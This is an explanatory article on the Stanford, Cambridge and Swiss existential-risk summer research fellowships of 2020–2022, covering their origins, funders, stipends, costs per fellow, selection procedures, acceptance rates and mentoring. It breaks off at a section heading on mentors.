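# The Stanford, Cambridge and Swiss existential-risk summer research fellowships, 2020–2022

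## What were these fellowships, and why were they created?

The existential-risk fellowships at Stanford, in Cambridge and in Switzerland were paid summer research programmes for students, including undergraduates, and recent graduates. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) and the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI), all student-focused, ran them between 2020 and 2022. Each fellow spent the summer researching one question about a threat to human survival, with a more experienced researcher as mentor, and tried to have something written by the end.

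Existential risks are events that "could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically curtail humanity's ...", according to the *FLI June 2021 Newsletter* (Gilgallon, 2021) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that makes grants in the field. The second half of this definition covers disasters that leave survivors. Stephen Luby, one of SERI's two founding professors, gave the example of a collapse in which people lose all their science and art, most can no longer read, and there is "no hope of recovery" (*Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats*, The Stanford Daily, 2020).

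Global catastrophic risk is the wider term, covering any worldwide disaster, recoverable or not. SERI did not distinguish the two terms very carefully. It said it would work on global catastrophic risks, but defined these as risks of destroying civilisation or wiping out the species, which is close to the narrower term. Luby and his colleague Paul Edwards did not even count Covid-19, then in its first months, as such a risk, because it seemed unlikely to change the long-run course of humanity.

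Organisers sorted projects by cause area, the type of risk each one addressed. The usual areas were AI, biology (natural and engineered pandemics), nuclear weapons and extreme climate change, with a miscellaneous category for the rest. *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, a 2021 recommendation to donors by Founders Pledge, lists past Stanford projects including a study of the nuclear hotline and a forecast of "AI takeoff" speeds, or how quickly AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

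Work on AI was divided into alignment and governance. AI alignment is technical research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. AI governance is research on the laws, institutions and policies that steer how people build and use AI. In *Introduction to the CERI Summer Research Fellowship*, CERI's organisers justified including AI by arguing that general, superintelligent machines could overhaul the world's economies and balance of power.

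Most of the organisers and most of the money came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. According to The Stanford Daily, the movement tries to steer college students towards jobs in which they can help address very large problems. This focus on careers shaped the fellowships more than any particular theory of risk did.

### A class at Stanford

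SERI grew out of a course. Luby, an epidemiologist in Stanford's School of Medicine who had worked at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, emailed Edwards, a new Stanford hire he had never met, to ask whether he wanted to teach a class on preventing human extinction. Edwards said yes at once. He had spent thirty years on climate change and, before that, had studied the role of computers in nuclear war. Neither man was an AI researcher. Their class, "Preventing Human Extinction", first ran in spring 2019 and covered climate change, nuclear war, plague and uncontrollable AI. It had about 100 students in its second year.

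Luby was surprised by the interest, which outsiders also noticed. Luby said that someone from effective altruism, "maybe Kuhan", contacted the two professors, and that Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, contacted him. Kuhan Jeyapragasan was president of the student group Stanford Effective Altruism. The newspaper later amended its article to clarify that Jeyapragasan had not linked the professors to the foundation's money, so the student group and the funder seem to have made contact separately.

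Open Philanthropy recommended a first grant of $250,000 in December 2019, according to its *Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*. Luby and Edwards planned to spend it on student research and a speaker series. SERI launched on 15 May 2020, according to EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, and planned to focus on the same two activities. Open Philanthropy then made a larger two-year grant, whose purposes now included student fellowships and career development.

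Formally, SERI was an alliance of Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, Stanford Global Health, the local effective altruists, and the university's programme in science, technology and society, which Edwards directed. Luby and Edwards led SERI. Jeyapragasan, who was finishing a master's degree, helped design the summer programme. He wanted to immerse ambitious students in a full-time network of people and ideas. He saw preventing extinction as a natural extension of effective altruism, because people who want the future to go well will want to prevent the catastrophes that would end it.

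Undergraduates applying for the first stipends had to find a mentor and write a project proposal. SERI received scores of detailed applications, more on climate change than on any other topic. Funding them all would have cost millions of dollars, and SERI had money for 10 to 20 projects.

### Oxford drops out as Cambridge and Switzerland start

The format predates Stanford's fellowship. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects, ran a six-week fellowship in the summer of 2020, online because of the pandemic. FHI had taken over the idea from the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports effective altruism groups and events and that wanted to stop running its own summer fellowship.

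The organisers' account, *Review of FHI's Summer Research Fellowship 2020*, is the best evidence of how much demand went unmet for lack of places. The earlier fellowship had drawn about 90 applications in 2019, whereas FHI received about 300 and took 27 people. Mentors were easier to find than feared by the organisers, who recruited 18 without a thorough search. They had contact with at least ten more who they thought would have helped if a fellow had been working on the right topic.

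Oxford's FHI then announced on its *Summer Research Fellowship* page that the programme "will not open for applications in 2021", without giving a reason. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants under EA Funds, which channels donations within effective altruism. In the fund's *July 2021* report, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, its chair, Asya Bergal, took the cancellation as a sign that there might not be enough summer places for students who could become very strong researchers.

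Bergal noted that other programmes had filled up and were referring students to CHERI, which had told four of them that it could take them but might not be able to pay them. The fund covered their stipends. Bergal thought a cohort in which some people worked unpaid could become unhealthy. She said CHERI was too new for her to judge its quality, but she backed the grant partly because she thought some students learn and become more involved simply from having a somewhat structured place to do research.

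Stanford also filled part of the gap. Founders Pledge described SERI's 2021 summer programme as co-hosted with FHI researchers, so some of the Oxford people continued this work through Stanford.

Filling the gap is too simple an explanation for why CERI and CHERI were created. CERI began in April 2021 as a project at the University of Cambridge. According to *Announcing ERA*, the later notice in which its team handed the fellowship to a new organisation, CERI aimed to raise awareness of existential risk and promote research on it, with the summer fellowship as its flagship programme. The notice names no founder, and EA Forum's *Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative* entry describes a network of academics and students. Stanford's organisers counted CERI among the initiatives inspired by their own, and the two have similar names.

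Stanford's fellowship grew out of a university course that two professors taught. In Cambridge, a mix of students and full-time community builders (people effective altruist groups pay to recruit and support members) ran the fellowship, and students ran the introductory course that preceded it.

Naomi Nederlof set up the Swiss programme. She had directed EA Switzerland and EA Geneva, and became executive director of CHERI, a project of Effective Altruism Switzerland, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's staff profile *Naomi Nederlof*. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) lists her name with a grant for a six-week research programme on global catastrophic risks for undergraduate and graduate students in Switzerland. CHERI's name and mission statement don't tie it to one city or university.

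That mission statement is the clearest sign of copying. SERI had set out to "foster engagement from students and professors to produce meaningful work". The EA Forum's *Swiss Existential Risk Initiative* entry has the same phrase with "researchers" added to the list.

In a comment under *Long Term Future Fund May 2021 Grant Recommendations* (2021), one participant recalled that CHERI had first looked mainly to the Swiss community, then opened to candidates from elsewhere in Europe, including the UK, when demand that summer was higher than expected. The fund had already approved Nederlof's grant by then, so Oxford's absence explains CHERI's wider intake better than its creation.

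### The argument for paying students

The case for the fellowships starts from the neglect of existential risk. Gilgallon complained in a newsletter that efforts to reduce it receive "remarkably little funding and attention relative to their importance". Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, similarly argued that there are many such risks but few organisations working on them. If they are right, one more capable person adds more in this field than in a crowded one.

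Students have not yet settled on a career, so it is easier to influence their choice at twenty than to persuade them to change profession at forty. Founders Pledge wrote of a "talent pipeline" that would lead more people into the work. Luby and Edwards, both professors, observed that many students arrive so aware of the world's threats that they risk being paralysed by hopelessness, but respond with energy when a course turns to solutions.

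According to FHI's organisers, a summer fellowship can give someone a concrete opportunity, change their motivation, help them test their fit, introduce them to people already in the field and teach them what a good research question looks like. When Open Philanthropy funded SERI's summer programme, it described the aim as matching promising students with mentors. Pay matters because students who have to earn money over the summer could not otherwise test their fit.

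Founders Pledge also hoped that a successful initiative at Stanford might prompt other leading universities to start their own, since their administrators watch their peers. It saw a problem with academic incentives too, and quoted Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher, on doctoral students who put off applied work because their discipline regards it as intellectually undemanding. A prestigious post at Stanford might make such work respectable.

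On this reasoning, the research itself is close to a by-product. FHI's organisers thought six weeks was a little too short for a research project, but they did not mind much because they expected most of the value to come from changes in career plans, networks, and new knowledge and skills. CERI's organisers leaned the same way. *Introducing the Insights of an ERA Forum Sequence* (nandini, 2023) describes the mission since 2021 as growing the field of existential-risk research by training, mentoring and funding junior researchers. This view is in some tension with the mission statements of SERI and CHERI, which promised "meaningful work" by the students.

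The Oxford organisers had some weak evidence for their view. They asked fellows how the summer compared with what they would otherwise have done, and the average answer was 8.58 out of 10, though people who have just spent six friendly weeks with the organisers tend to be generous. In the same review, fifteen fellows reported some difficulty with their mental health. Four said that the fellowship had contributed, two of them because of its open-ended commitments and unclear paths to success. The organisers pointed out that the pandemic and the remote format made these reports harder to interpret, and twelve of the fifteen said that the programme had also supported them. Still, a fellowship that tells people the written result matters little gives them few ways of knowing whether they have done well.

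Founders Pledge recommended SERI to donors in 2021 but acknowledged in the same recommendation that its impact was "likely to be diffuse and slow" and would be hard to measure. An undergraduate who becomes interested in existential risk may not be able to affect anything for many years, and SERI would be only one influence on that person's career. Founders Pledge therefore claimed only that it was "plausible" that SERI could persuade students to devote all or part of their careers to the subject, and that some of them would become top scholars and policymakers.

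The recommendation is also weaker as independent evidence because Founders Pledge relied on background research by Open Philanthropy, which was already funding SERI and, as Founders Pledge disclosed, had made unrelated grants to Founders Pledge. Founders Pledge described two uses for the extra money, a postdoctoral fellow and part of Edwards's salary, so summer students would not have been the first to receive it. Each use would have cost about $100,000 a year.

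The value of a fellowship depends partly on what the fellow would have done without it. FHI's organisers wanted people for whom the summer would be better than their next-best option. The case for a fellowship is weakest for the applicants who look strongest on paper, since a student already set on a career in the field will probably get there anyway. Nederlof, commenting as naomi n on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, explained that CHERI had regarded some less committed applicants as its "high-risk/high-reward" candidates, because those who were already committed had a better chance of a similar place elsewhere.

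## How did the three programmes run from 2020 to 2022?

Only Stanford's programme ran in 2020, and it took only Stanford students. By the summer of 2022 all three were running and had more than 70 fellows between them.

The 2022 programmes are fairly well documented because organisers from each one supplied details for a joint survey of their fellows. The sources for 2020 and 2021 are mostly announcements and grant reports, which describe what people planned to do. "No source" in the table means that no public source has turned up for that detail.

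| Programme | Year | Dates | Length | Place | Fellows | Stipend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERI | 2020 | No source | No source | No source | 10 to 20 planned | $7,500 |
| SERI | 2021 | No source | 10 weeks | Remote | No source | No source |
| CERI | 2021 | No source | No source | No source | No source | No source, but much lower than in 2022 |
| CHERI | 2021 | No source | 6 weeks planned | No source | Up to 10 planned, then 4 more | No source |
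| SERI | 2022 | 13 June to 19 August | 10 weeks | Berkeley and remote | 28 or 33 | $7,500 |
| CERI | 2022 | 4 July to 9 September | 10 weeks | Cambridge | 24 | £5,600 (about $7,060) |
| CHERI | 2022 | 4 July to 28 August | 8 weeks | Mostly remote, with short meetings in person | 21 | CHF 6,000 (about $6,000) |

### 2020: Stanford undergraduates

SERI had applications within a week of its launch, so it had probably begun recruiting beforehand. The Stanford Daily reported that Open Philanthropy would fund a $7,500 stipend for each accepted project. At that rate, ten to twenty projects would cost $75,000 to $150,000. Open Philanthropy's first grant of $250,000 could have covered that, with money left for the speaker series.

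The newspaper's claim that funding every applicant would have cost millions is harder to believe. At $7,500 each, $2 million would pay for about 270 students, but only scores applied. The organisers may have been counting more than stipends, but more likely the figure was imprecise.

Students who did not receive a stipend could still do part-time projects or attend the speaker series, where some of the summer's mentors were due to talk.

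The article came out before the summer began, and no later account records the dates, the number of students, or whether anyone could work on campus in the first months of the pandemic. Founders Pledge published its list of past projects in 2021, when SERI had completed only one summer, so the studies of the nuclear hotline and of AI takeoff speeds probably date from 2020. EA Funds counted 12 undergraduate affiliates at SERI the following spring. That is within the planned range, but an affiliate was not necessarily a summer fellow.

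### 2021: three programmes at short notice

In its second summer, SERI opened the programme to applicants from anywhere in the world, not just Stanford students. The programme was entirely online and lasted ten weeks, according to SERI's *Summer research internship* (2021). Researchers from FHI had offered to help run it. SERI moved the application deadline to 21 April because it was holding a conference the weekend before, and asked people to ignore the earlier date on FHI's website.

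Going online made it much easier to admit students from other countries, because remote fellows didn't need visas or housing. SERI ran into visa problems as soon as it returned to meeting in person.

The best clue to the size of the 2021 cohort is a $210,000 grant for stipends, exactly enough for 28 at $7,500 each. Open Philanthropy recommended the grant and paid it to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which handled money and administration for university groups working on these risks.

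This calculation assumes a stipend of $7,500 in 2021. That is a fair guess, because SERI offered that amount in 2020 and paid it again in 2022, but no source confirms it. The even division is weak evidence, since $210,000 also pays for exactly 30 stipends of $7,000 or 35 of $6,000. SERI could also have paid some fellows from other funds. A cohort of about 30 is therefore plausible but not established.

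The date of this grant is uncertain. *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowship* (2021), published by Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, puts the award in May 2021. Good Ventures' text for the next year's grant describes it as support from March 2021. SERI knew what it could spend before applications closed if the March date is right, but was choosing fellows before the award if it came in May.

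CERI's first summer is the least documented of the seven. Nandini Shiralkar founded the fellowship during the pandemic, according to Trinity College Cambridge's *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship* (2023). CERI itself began only in April 2021, leaving a few months at most to find fellows, mentors and money. According to the 2022 survey's write-up, CERI paid fellows much more in 2022 than in 2021, so the first fellows were paid.

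The number of Cambridge fellows in 2021, the first summer, can only be estimated from a later total. ERA, the organisation that took over the fellowship, expected to have supported over 60 fellows by the end of summer 2023. There were 24 in 2022, which leaves at least 37 for 2021 and 2023 together. If the 2023 cohort was about as large as the 2022 cohort, a rough guess is 12 to 20 fellows in 2021.

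CHERI's plans are better known because the Long-Term Future Fund publicly explained its grants. The fund gave $34,064 for a six-week programme with up to ten students, partly to help with their stipends. Ozzie Gooen, a guest manager who assessed the application, trusted the organisers with a group that size because effective altruists in Geneva had run in-person events without notable problems. Planning was still at an early stage. Some advisors had agreed to take part, but CHERI needed more, so Gooen used the grant report to ask suitable readers to get in touch.

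He was also unsure how many promising students at Swiss universities would be left for CHERI, because SERI and others already accepted applicants from all over the world. In fact, other programmes filled up and referred four students to CHERI, and the fund's second grant, of $11,094, paid for them. Bergal and colleagues say the money covered stipends, work hours and retreat costs, so the plan included at least one in-person gathering.

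CHERI planned places for 14 students that summer, but no final count is available. It later renamed itself Pivotal Research and described its 2024 fellowship as its fourth (Pivotal Research, 2024), which fits a first summer in 2021 and one every year since.

### 2022: three answers to the question of place

By 2022 universities and offices had reopened, and each programme had to decide how much of the summer its fellows should spend together. CERI brought everyone to Cambridge, SERI split its fellows between an office and their homes, and CHERI kept its fellows at home but gathered them for short periods.

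CERI had the simplest arrangement. In its call for applicants, CERI (2022) promised a £5,600 stipend, a room in a Cambridge college, food, all travel expenses and a desk in a central office. Fellows lived at Emmanuel College and worked in the same office for ten weeks. They could also join a group research project alongside their own, and the organisers planned trips to Oxford and London.

CERI had hoped for 20 to 30 fellows and took 24. More than 60 per cent were undergraduates, according to *Announcing ERA*, so for many this may have been their first research job. The fellows presented their work at a symposium, and CERI put most of the talks on YouTube. It held some back for reasons that included "infohazards", meaning information that could do harm if it spread.

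SERI moved to Berkeley, about an hour from Stanford. It announced the programme on 1 April. SERI (2022) described the fellowship as in-person and open to anyone, though it mainly wanted undergraduate and graduate students. SERI could not help with visas, so international applicants could only take part remotely. More than 60 per cent of the fellows were remote. A student in Europe who wanted to spend the summer in an office with other fellows was therefore better off applying to Cambridge.

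*Enabling Research in X-Risk*, a Laidlaw Scholars Network blog post by an assistant organiser, describes the Berkeley side. The team rented shared office space from WeWork and fitted it out with help from its neighbour Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation that provides offices and websites for people working on AI risk. The organisers wanted researchers on different subjects to run into each other. They also ran virtual events for the remote fellows, which was awkward because the fellows were spread across time zones in the United States and Europe, and flew them to Berkeley for a retreat.

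This account differs slightly from what the organisers reported for the survey. The blog post describes a three-day retreat, but according to SERI's entry in the survey's write-up, everyone was together for a week, from 25 to 31 July. Both can be right if the retreat was only part of that week. The post also calls the fellowship a 12-week programme, but SERI's dates and announcement give ten weeks. The assistant organiser started work before the fellows arrived and may have counted the preparation time.

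The sources disagree on SERI's headcount. One line of the survey's write-up lists 33 participants, 12 in person and 21 remote, while another lists 11 in person and 17 remote, a total of 28. The blog post gives 30 researchers. The person who compiled the write-up warned that some entries might be out of date because they reflected plans at the start of the summer, so one of its figures may be a plan and the other a later count, but it is unclear which is which. With 21 fellows at CHERI and 24 at CERI, the write-up's figures put the total for the three programmes that summer at either 73 or 78.

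CHERI's fellows met for a week from 4 to 8 July and again for the closing weekend of 26 to 28 August. In between, they could attend two gatherings to work side by side, and a small group was arranging to stay in one place together. The organisers chose this format partly to test whether some time together brings most of the benefit of a whole summer together. The fellows' answers gave the idea some support, but the test was rough because the programmes also differed in length, pay and the kind of people they admitted.

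The programmes seem to have run fairly smoothly. In the survey, only a few fellows reported losing many hours to organisational problems. One CERI fellow reported losing 200 hours, half of a ten-week summer at 40 hours a week, yet rated the programme 7 out of 10 for enjoyment. Three CHERI fellows reported losing between 30 and 100 hours. The survey's compiler suspected that some people had misread a badly worded question. Many fellows did not answer the surveys, and the compiler had helped CERI design its application process, though not run the summer.

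### Who paid

Open Philanthropy paid for most of this. Between December 2019 and June 2022 it recommended about $2.36 million for SERI in four grants. The largest was the two-year grant of $1.5 million. Some of that may have gone to summer fellows, but Open Philanthropy also meant it to cover research, speakers and support for faculty. Only two grants were specifically for the summer programme, the $210,000 grant of 2021 and a $400,000 grant in June 2022, the month the fellows started (Open Philanthropy, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowships (2022)*, 2022).

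The EA Forum's entry on SERI gives a lower total of "over $1.5 million" from Open Philanthropy by June 2022, along with $125,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of work on existential risk, and $60,000 from EA Funds. The entry probably leaves out the two grants that went through BERI.

In his assessment of the $60,000 grant, Gooen explained that SERI used BERI because it could pay for many useful things that universities tend not to fund. He added that the most prestigious universities sometimes have the most restrictive rules. He had used BERI to pay contractors on a project of his own, which he did not think he could have done otherwise.

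The $60,000 was for stipends and support for researchers over about a year, small grants to graduate students, a spring conference, future courses at Stanford and BERI's own running costs. No breakdown is available, so no part of it can safely be included in a cost per summer fellow.

This grant was also meant to make SERI less dependent on one funder, which Open Philanthropy and BERI both wanted. Gooen recognised that a second funder adds very little if it simply trusts the first one's judgement. He made his own enquiries, but only by asking a few people close to Stanford's effective altruists, who gave "glowing reviews". Bergal, who chaired the fund, was also an employee of Open Philanthropy, though she stressed that her grant reports expressed her personal views. SERI's funding was therefore less diverse than a list of its donors suggests.

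The Long-Term Future Fund mattered much more to CHERI. The fund's two grants, totalling $45,158, are the only money for the Swiss programme in 2021 with a known source. The 2022 programme was much larger. Stipends of CHF 6,000 for 21 fellows come to CHF 126,000 before any travel, housing or staff, and no source found identifies who paid them.

Sources differ on how much Open Philanthropy gave CERI for its fellowship. Open Philanthropy reports a grant of $509,543 for a summer research programme in Cambridge, and its *Existential Risks Alliance Cambridge Fellowship* dates the grant to March 2022. According to the EA Forum, CERI had received nearly $750,000 from Open Philanthropy for the fellowship by July 2022, about $240,000 more.

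It could be a separate grant, perhaps for the first summer or for preparing the second, or it could come from a change to the amount of a single grant. Open Philanthropy does revise its figures, and it updated the amount of its 2023 grant to CERI's successor as late as April 2025. That grant, which paid for a fellowship after these three summers, stands at £661,720 (about $822,620).

### What a place cost

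The 2022 stipends were almost the same per week. SERI paid $7,500 for ten weeks and CHERI paid roughly $6,000 for eight, so both came to about $750 a week. CERI paid £5,600, about $706 a week at that summer's exchange rate, and also gave fellows free housing and food. SERI paid remote and in-person fellows the same stipend, but covered travel and accommodation only for those who attended in person.

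CHERI, the Swiss programme, had planned to pay much less but raised its stipend to match the other two. The three programmes were recruiting at the same time through the same channels, so a student with two offers might otherwise have chosen by pay. All but two of the fellows who answered the survey's question about pay were happy with the amount, and many thought it more than sufficient.

CHERI's funding per student was much lower in its first summer. The $11,094 for four extra students in 2021 came to about $2,770 each, less than half of the 2022 stipend. Part of the difference is that CHERI planned six weeks in 2021 and ran for eight in 2022, but $2,770 over six weeks is still only about $460 a week. That money also had to cover work hours and retreat costs, so the stipend itself was even lower. The main grant came to about $3,400 for each of ten students.

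CHERI also requested the $11,094 to add students to a programme it already had, so the figure does not show what a whole programme cost. The full cost would depend heavily on whether Nederlof and her colleagues were paid from other sources or worked partly unpaid, which the grant reports do not make clear.

By a rough calculation, SERI's stipends in 2022 came to $210,000 if there were 28 fellows and $247,500 if there were 33. (The previous year's stipend grant was also $210,000, but it was for a different cohort.) That would have left between about $150,000 and $190,000 of Open Philanthropy's $400,000 grant for the office, housing, flights and staff. The whole grant comes to between $12,100 and $14,300 per fellow, but the true cost could have been higher because SERI could also draw on its $1.5 million grant.

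If the whole $750,000 paid for the 2022 summer, CERI's cost was $31,250 for each of its 24 fellows. If some of it paid for 2021, the first cohort must be counted too, but its size is unknown. With 15 fellows in 2021, for instance, the cost would fall to about $19,200 each. If the right amount is the $509,543 in Open Philanthropy's own record, and all of it went on 2022, the cost would be about $21,200 each.

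So CERI's programme can look two and a half times as expensive per head as SERI's or only about a third more expensive, depending on which year the money belongs to. Stipends are the only part of CERI's costs that can be worked out with some confidence. They came to £134,400 (about $169,000) for 24 fellows, a third of the smaller total. Most of the rest presumably went on rooms, meals, travel, the office and staff.

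## How were fellows chosen?

CERI offered the most generous package in 2022 and drew the most applications, about 650 for 24 places. SERI received about 325 and CHERI about 80. All three programmes used a written stage followed by interviews, but they asked applicants to write very different things, and SERI changed its method from one year to the next.

### Stanford's early proposals

In 2020, Stanford required applicants to find their own mentor and write a proposal. This favoured students who already knew a professor well enough to ask for a summer of supervision, and those who knew the subject, since a newcomer has little idea whom to ask.

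For the second summer, SERI still asked for a proposal but gave applicants a lot of help with it. In an undated guide, SERI asked for fewer than 500 words containing a research question, a method, an argument that the project would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe, and the applicant's main doubts. The guide probably dates from spring 2021, because it includes a list of project ideas from 2020 and SERI (2021) pointed people to a page of advice when it opened the programme to applicants worldwide.

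Many applications to SERI failed because the applicants did not argue convincingly that their project would help prevent a catastrophe. A topic related to climate or pandemics was not enough. According to SERI's guide, a study of how climate change affects health in California was out of scope, but a study of the worst outcomes that climate models imply for solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) was in scope.

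SERI also considered whether a project would fit into ten weeks. It thought that was enough time to build simple models of how states bargain in a crisis, but too little to work out which government policies would best reduce the risk of pandemics. It was rarely interested in shallow overviews of problems that already had experts. It rejected a question about which institutions would better represent future generations, calling it uninformed because several papers had already answered it.

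SERI wrote part of this advice for people with little research experience. It suggested that they start with the Wikipedia article on their topic and its references, and it held office hours to help them narrow down ideas. An outsider who followed the guide could have written a respectable proposal. Even so, the proposal tested whether applicants could already plan research, a skill that a first research job is supposed to teach.

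### Three procedures in 2022

By 2022 SERI had dropped the proposal and asked applicants for short answers to set questions, which it expected to take most people one to four hours. A programme coordinator and the manager responsible for the applicant's cause area assessed the answers, and the same manager then held the interview, so a lot depended on one person's judgement. Applications closed on 17 April and the fellowship began on 13 June, which left SERI only eight weeks to choose the fellows and prepare the programme.

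CERI judged candidates on their ability to contribute to the community of existential-risk researchers and on their motivation to reduce the risks. The main part of the application was a set of essay questions that took about two hours. The lead for the cause area and one other person marked each application blind, and the best applicants went on to a short interview. It is unclear from CERI's description whether "blind" meant that the markers did not see names or that they did not see each other's marks. After accepting the fellows, CERI worked with them to develop their project ideas.

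At two hours each, the 650 applications took about 1,300 hours to write, or 54 hours for every place. Markers had to do about 1,300 readings before the interviews. CERI's deadline was 3 April, and it had promised to notify successful applicants by the middle or end of April. It assessed applications as they came in, which eased the time pressure a little.

In CHERI's first round, applicants could send either a one-page project proposal or a list of five questions they might research. The list suited applicants who were curious about the subject but did not yet have a plan. In the second round, CHERI interviewed candidates and gave them a written reasoning test that included a short essay.

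In 2023, CERI's successor in Cambridge, ERA, took 31 people from 631 applications. ERA concluded in its *Hiring Retrospective* (2023) that one person should have marked the same question for every applicant, instead of marking each application as a whole. Marking by question makes answers easier to compare and stops a strong first answer from influencing how the marker judges the next one. ERA also thought that the form was slightly too long and that it should have been clearer about how much experience it wanted. The 2022 round may have had some of the same faults, though having a second marker would have helped.

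### The odds of getting in

| Programme, 2022 | Applications | Fellows | Share admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERI | About 325 | 33 (or 28) | 10% (or 9%) |
| CERI | About 650 | 24 | 4% |
| CHERI | About 80 | 21 | 26% |

SERI's acceptance rate was close to the Oxford fellowship's 9 per cent in 2020. Applicants to CHERI were about seven times as likely to be accepted as applicants to CERI.

These rates slightly understate a person's chances of selection. ERA let people apply in more than one cause area, and its 631 applications in 2023 came from 556 people. If CERI's 650 applications included the same proportion of duplicates, they came from about 570 people, and the rate rises from 3.7 to 4.2 per cent. The rates also count only fellows who took part, so they leave out anyone who turned down an offer.

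Many people must have applied to more than one programme. CERI encouraged its applicants to look at the others, and in 2021 one of SERI's mentors said that people usually need to apply to many things to get into one. The number of students who applied must therefore have been lower than the three programmes' combined total of about 1,000. A student who applied to all three had a better chance of getting a place than any single row of the table suggests.

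Applicants' chances may also have differed by subject. CERI's organisers expected about ten fellows to work on AI safety, according to *Introduction to the CERI Summer Research Fellowship*, but CERI did not publish how many of the 650 applicants were competing for those places.

### Who could apply, and who heard about it

SERI accepted applicants from anywhere in the world in 2021, then narrowed its intake again. In 2022, a visa rule meant international applicants could only take part remotely. SERI seems to have left this rule out of its announcement at first, and updated the post after a reader asked whether applicants needed the legal right to work in the United States. By 2025, SERI was again accepting only Stanford students.

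CHERI widened its eligibility rules over time. In 2021 it was open to students at Swiss universities and Swiss students abroad, including those starting or finishing their studies that year, and it later accepted applicants from elsewhere in Europe. CERI had the most open rules. It accepted people from any subject and at any stage, expected students and people early in their careers to benefit most, and particularly encouraged undergraduates to apply.

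All three programmes advertised mainly within effective altruism, which limited who could benefit from their open eligibility rules. SERI used the EA Forum, the movement's conferences in London and Boston, and individual messages. CERI used the forum and the movement's groups on Slack, a messaging service, but also spent about £500 on LinkedIn and Facebook advertising. CHERI used Slack groups and personal messages too, and promoted itself at SERI's conference.

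The write-up of the 2022 survey also listed Facebook among CHERI's methods. Nederlof corrected this in a comment, saying that CHERI had used the newsletters of Swiss universities, not Facebook. Most of the applicants who were unfamiliar with existential-risk research had come through those newsletters. University newsletters reach students who have never heard of effective altruism, which posts on the EA Forum rarely do.

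Recruiting beyond these networks is difficult. ERA tried "quite hard" to promote its 2023 fellowship, but personal connections and effective altruist sources still brought in more applications than anything else.

### Few women

Among fellows who answered the survey, the share of women ranged from 14 per cent at SERI to 30 per cent at CERI. The shortage of women seemed worst in technical AI safety work.

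The groups were small, so one person could shift these percentages by several points. Only the last of the survey's three questionnaires asked about gender, and 50 people, about two thirds of all fellows, completed it. If 20 of them were at SERI, 14 per cent would be about three women, and a fourth would have raised the share to 20 per cent.

CERI's higher share of women may not be due to blind marking. CERI also had a much larger pool of applicants and advertised outside effective altruism, and it may not have hidden names at all. None of the programmes published the share of women among its applicants, so there is no way to tell whether few women applied or the programmes rejected them at a higher rate.

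### Committed applicants or newcomers

Every programme had to decide how much weight to give an applicant's existing commitment to reducing existential risk. A committed student is likely to use the summer well, but would probably have entered the field anyway.

As an invented example, suppose one applicant has a 90 per cent chance of a career in the field without the fellowship, which can therefore add ten points at most. Another applicant, new to the field, has a 20 per cent chance, which a good summer would raise to 40. She would probably still end up doing something else, but the fellowship would have added at least twice as much. On this measure a programme should prefer the newcomer, if it can identify the newcomers who will respond.

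The probability of a career in the field is too narrow a measure, though, because it doesn't capture whether a committed student becomes a better researcher or enters the field a year earlier. Newcomers may also need more teaching, and some will discover that they dislike the work.

Motivation was one of CERI's two selection criteria. This did not necessarily exclude newcomers, but applicants who had already read about existential risk for a year could more easily write a persuasive essay about reducing it. One of CERI's organisers later acknowledged that, with more than 650 applications for about 24 places, the programme might have selected more strongly for previous engagement than a smaller programme would.

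CHERI deliberately accepted some "high-risk/high-reward" newcomers. The survey fits Nederlof's account, since CHERI's fellows were less committed to careers in the field than those at SERI and CERI, and their commitment changed more over the summer, though for some it fell.

The survey's compiler had suggested two other explanations before Nederlof commented. With only 80 applications, CHERI may have had too few committed candidates to fill its places, or its contacts may have been in less committed parts of the movement. Both are compatible with her explanation, since the university newsletters brought newcomers into the pool and CHERI then chose some of them on purpose. It is unclear how many newcomers it would have chosen if 650 people had applied.

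The Chicago School of Existential Risk, at the University of Chicago, ran a 12-week in-person programme on risks from AI and biology for undergraduates and graduate students. Open Philanthropy supported it in June 2022. That summer its organiser advertised only to the university's own students, and about two thirds of the fellows were new to effective altruism or existential risk.

The organiser reported that those newcomers came to see the work as much more important and felt much more familiar with it. Many also wrote that they intended to work on related topics, which they had not said at the start.

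This is the best evidence for admitting newcomers, but it is not strong. The organiser gave no figures and used a separate survey, so the answers cannot be compared directly with those from the other three programmes. Greater familiarity is almost guaranteed after 12 weeks of full-time study. Fellows stated their intentions at the end of a paid summer, to the people who had paid for it, and those intentions may not last until their first job application. The rise in perceived importance is more interesting, because people can learn a lot about a subject and decide that others have exaggerated it.

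Later experience in Cambridge suggests that a lack of background is not a serious obstacle. Some of the 2023 fellows had never explicitly engaged with existential risk, so ERA began with a two-day workshop on the main concepts and methods. The organisers thought it brought everyone up to the same level fairly quickly and helped the least experienced fellows most. A few who already knew the field found it slightly less useful. Two days of an eight-week programme are worth spending this way if they allow the programme to choose people for their ability rather than for what they have already read.

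## How were fellows mentored?

Every fellow had a mentor, who advised on one project while continuing their own work. CERI promised its 2022 fellows weekly meetings. The *Mentor Interest Form for the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative Summer Research Fellowship* set mentors' pay at £40 an hour over the ten weeks. A fellow who worked 40 hours a week earned £14 an hour, plus a room and meals.

No source was found for mentors' pay at SERI or CHERI, or for how often mentors met their fellows. Stanford University's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative Summer Fellowship* promises 2026 fellows weekly advice from "a faculty member, postdoctoral scholar, or industry expert", but the arrangement may have been different in earlier summers.

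### Who the mentors were

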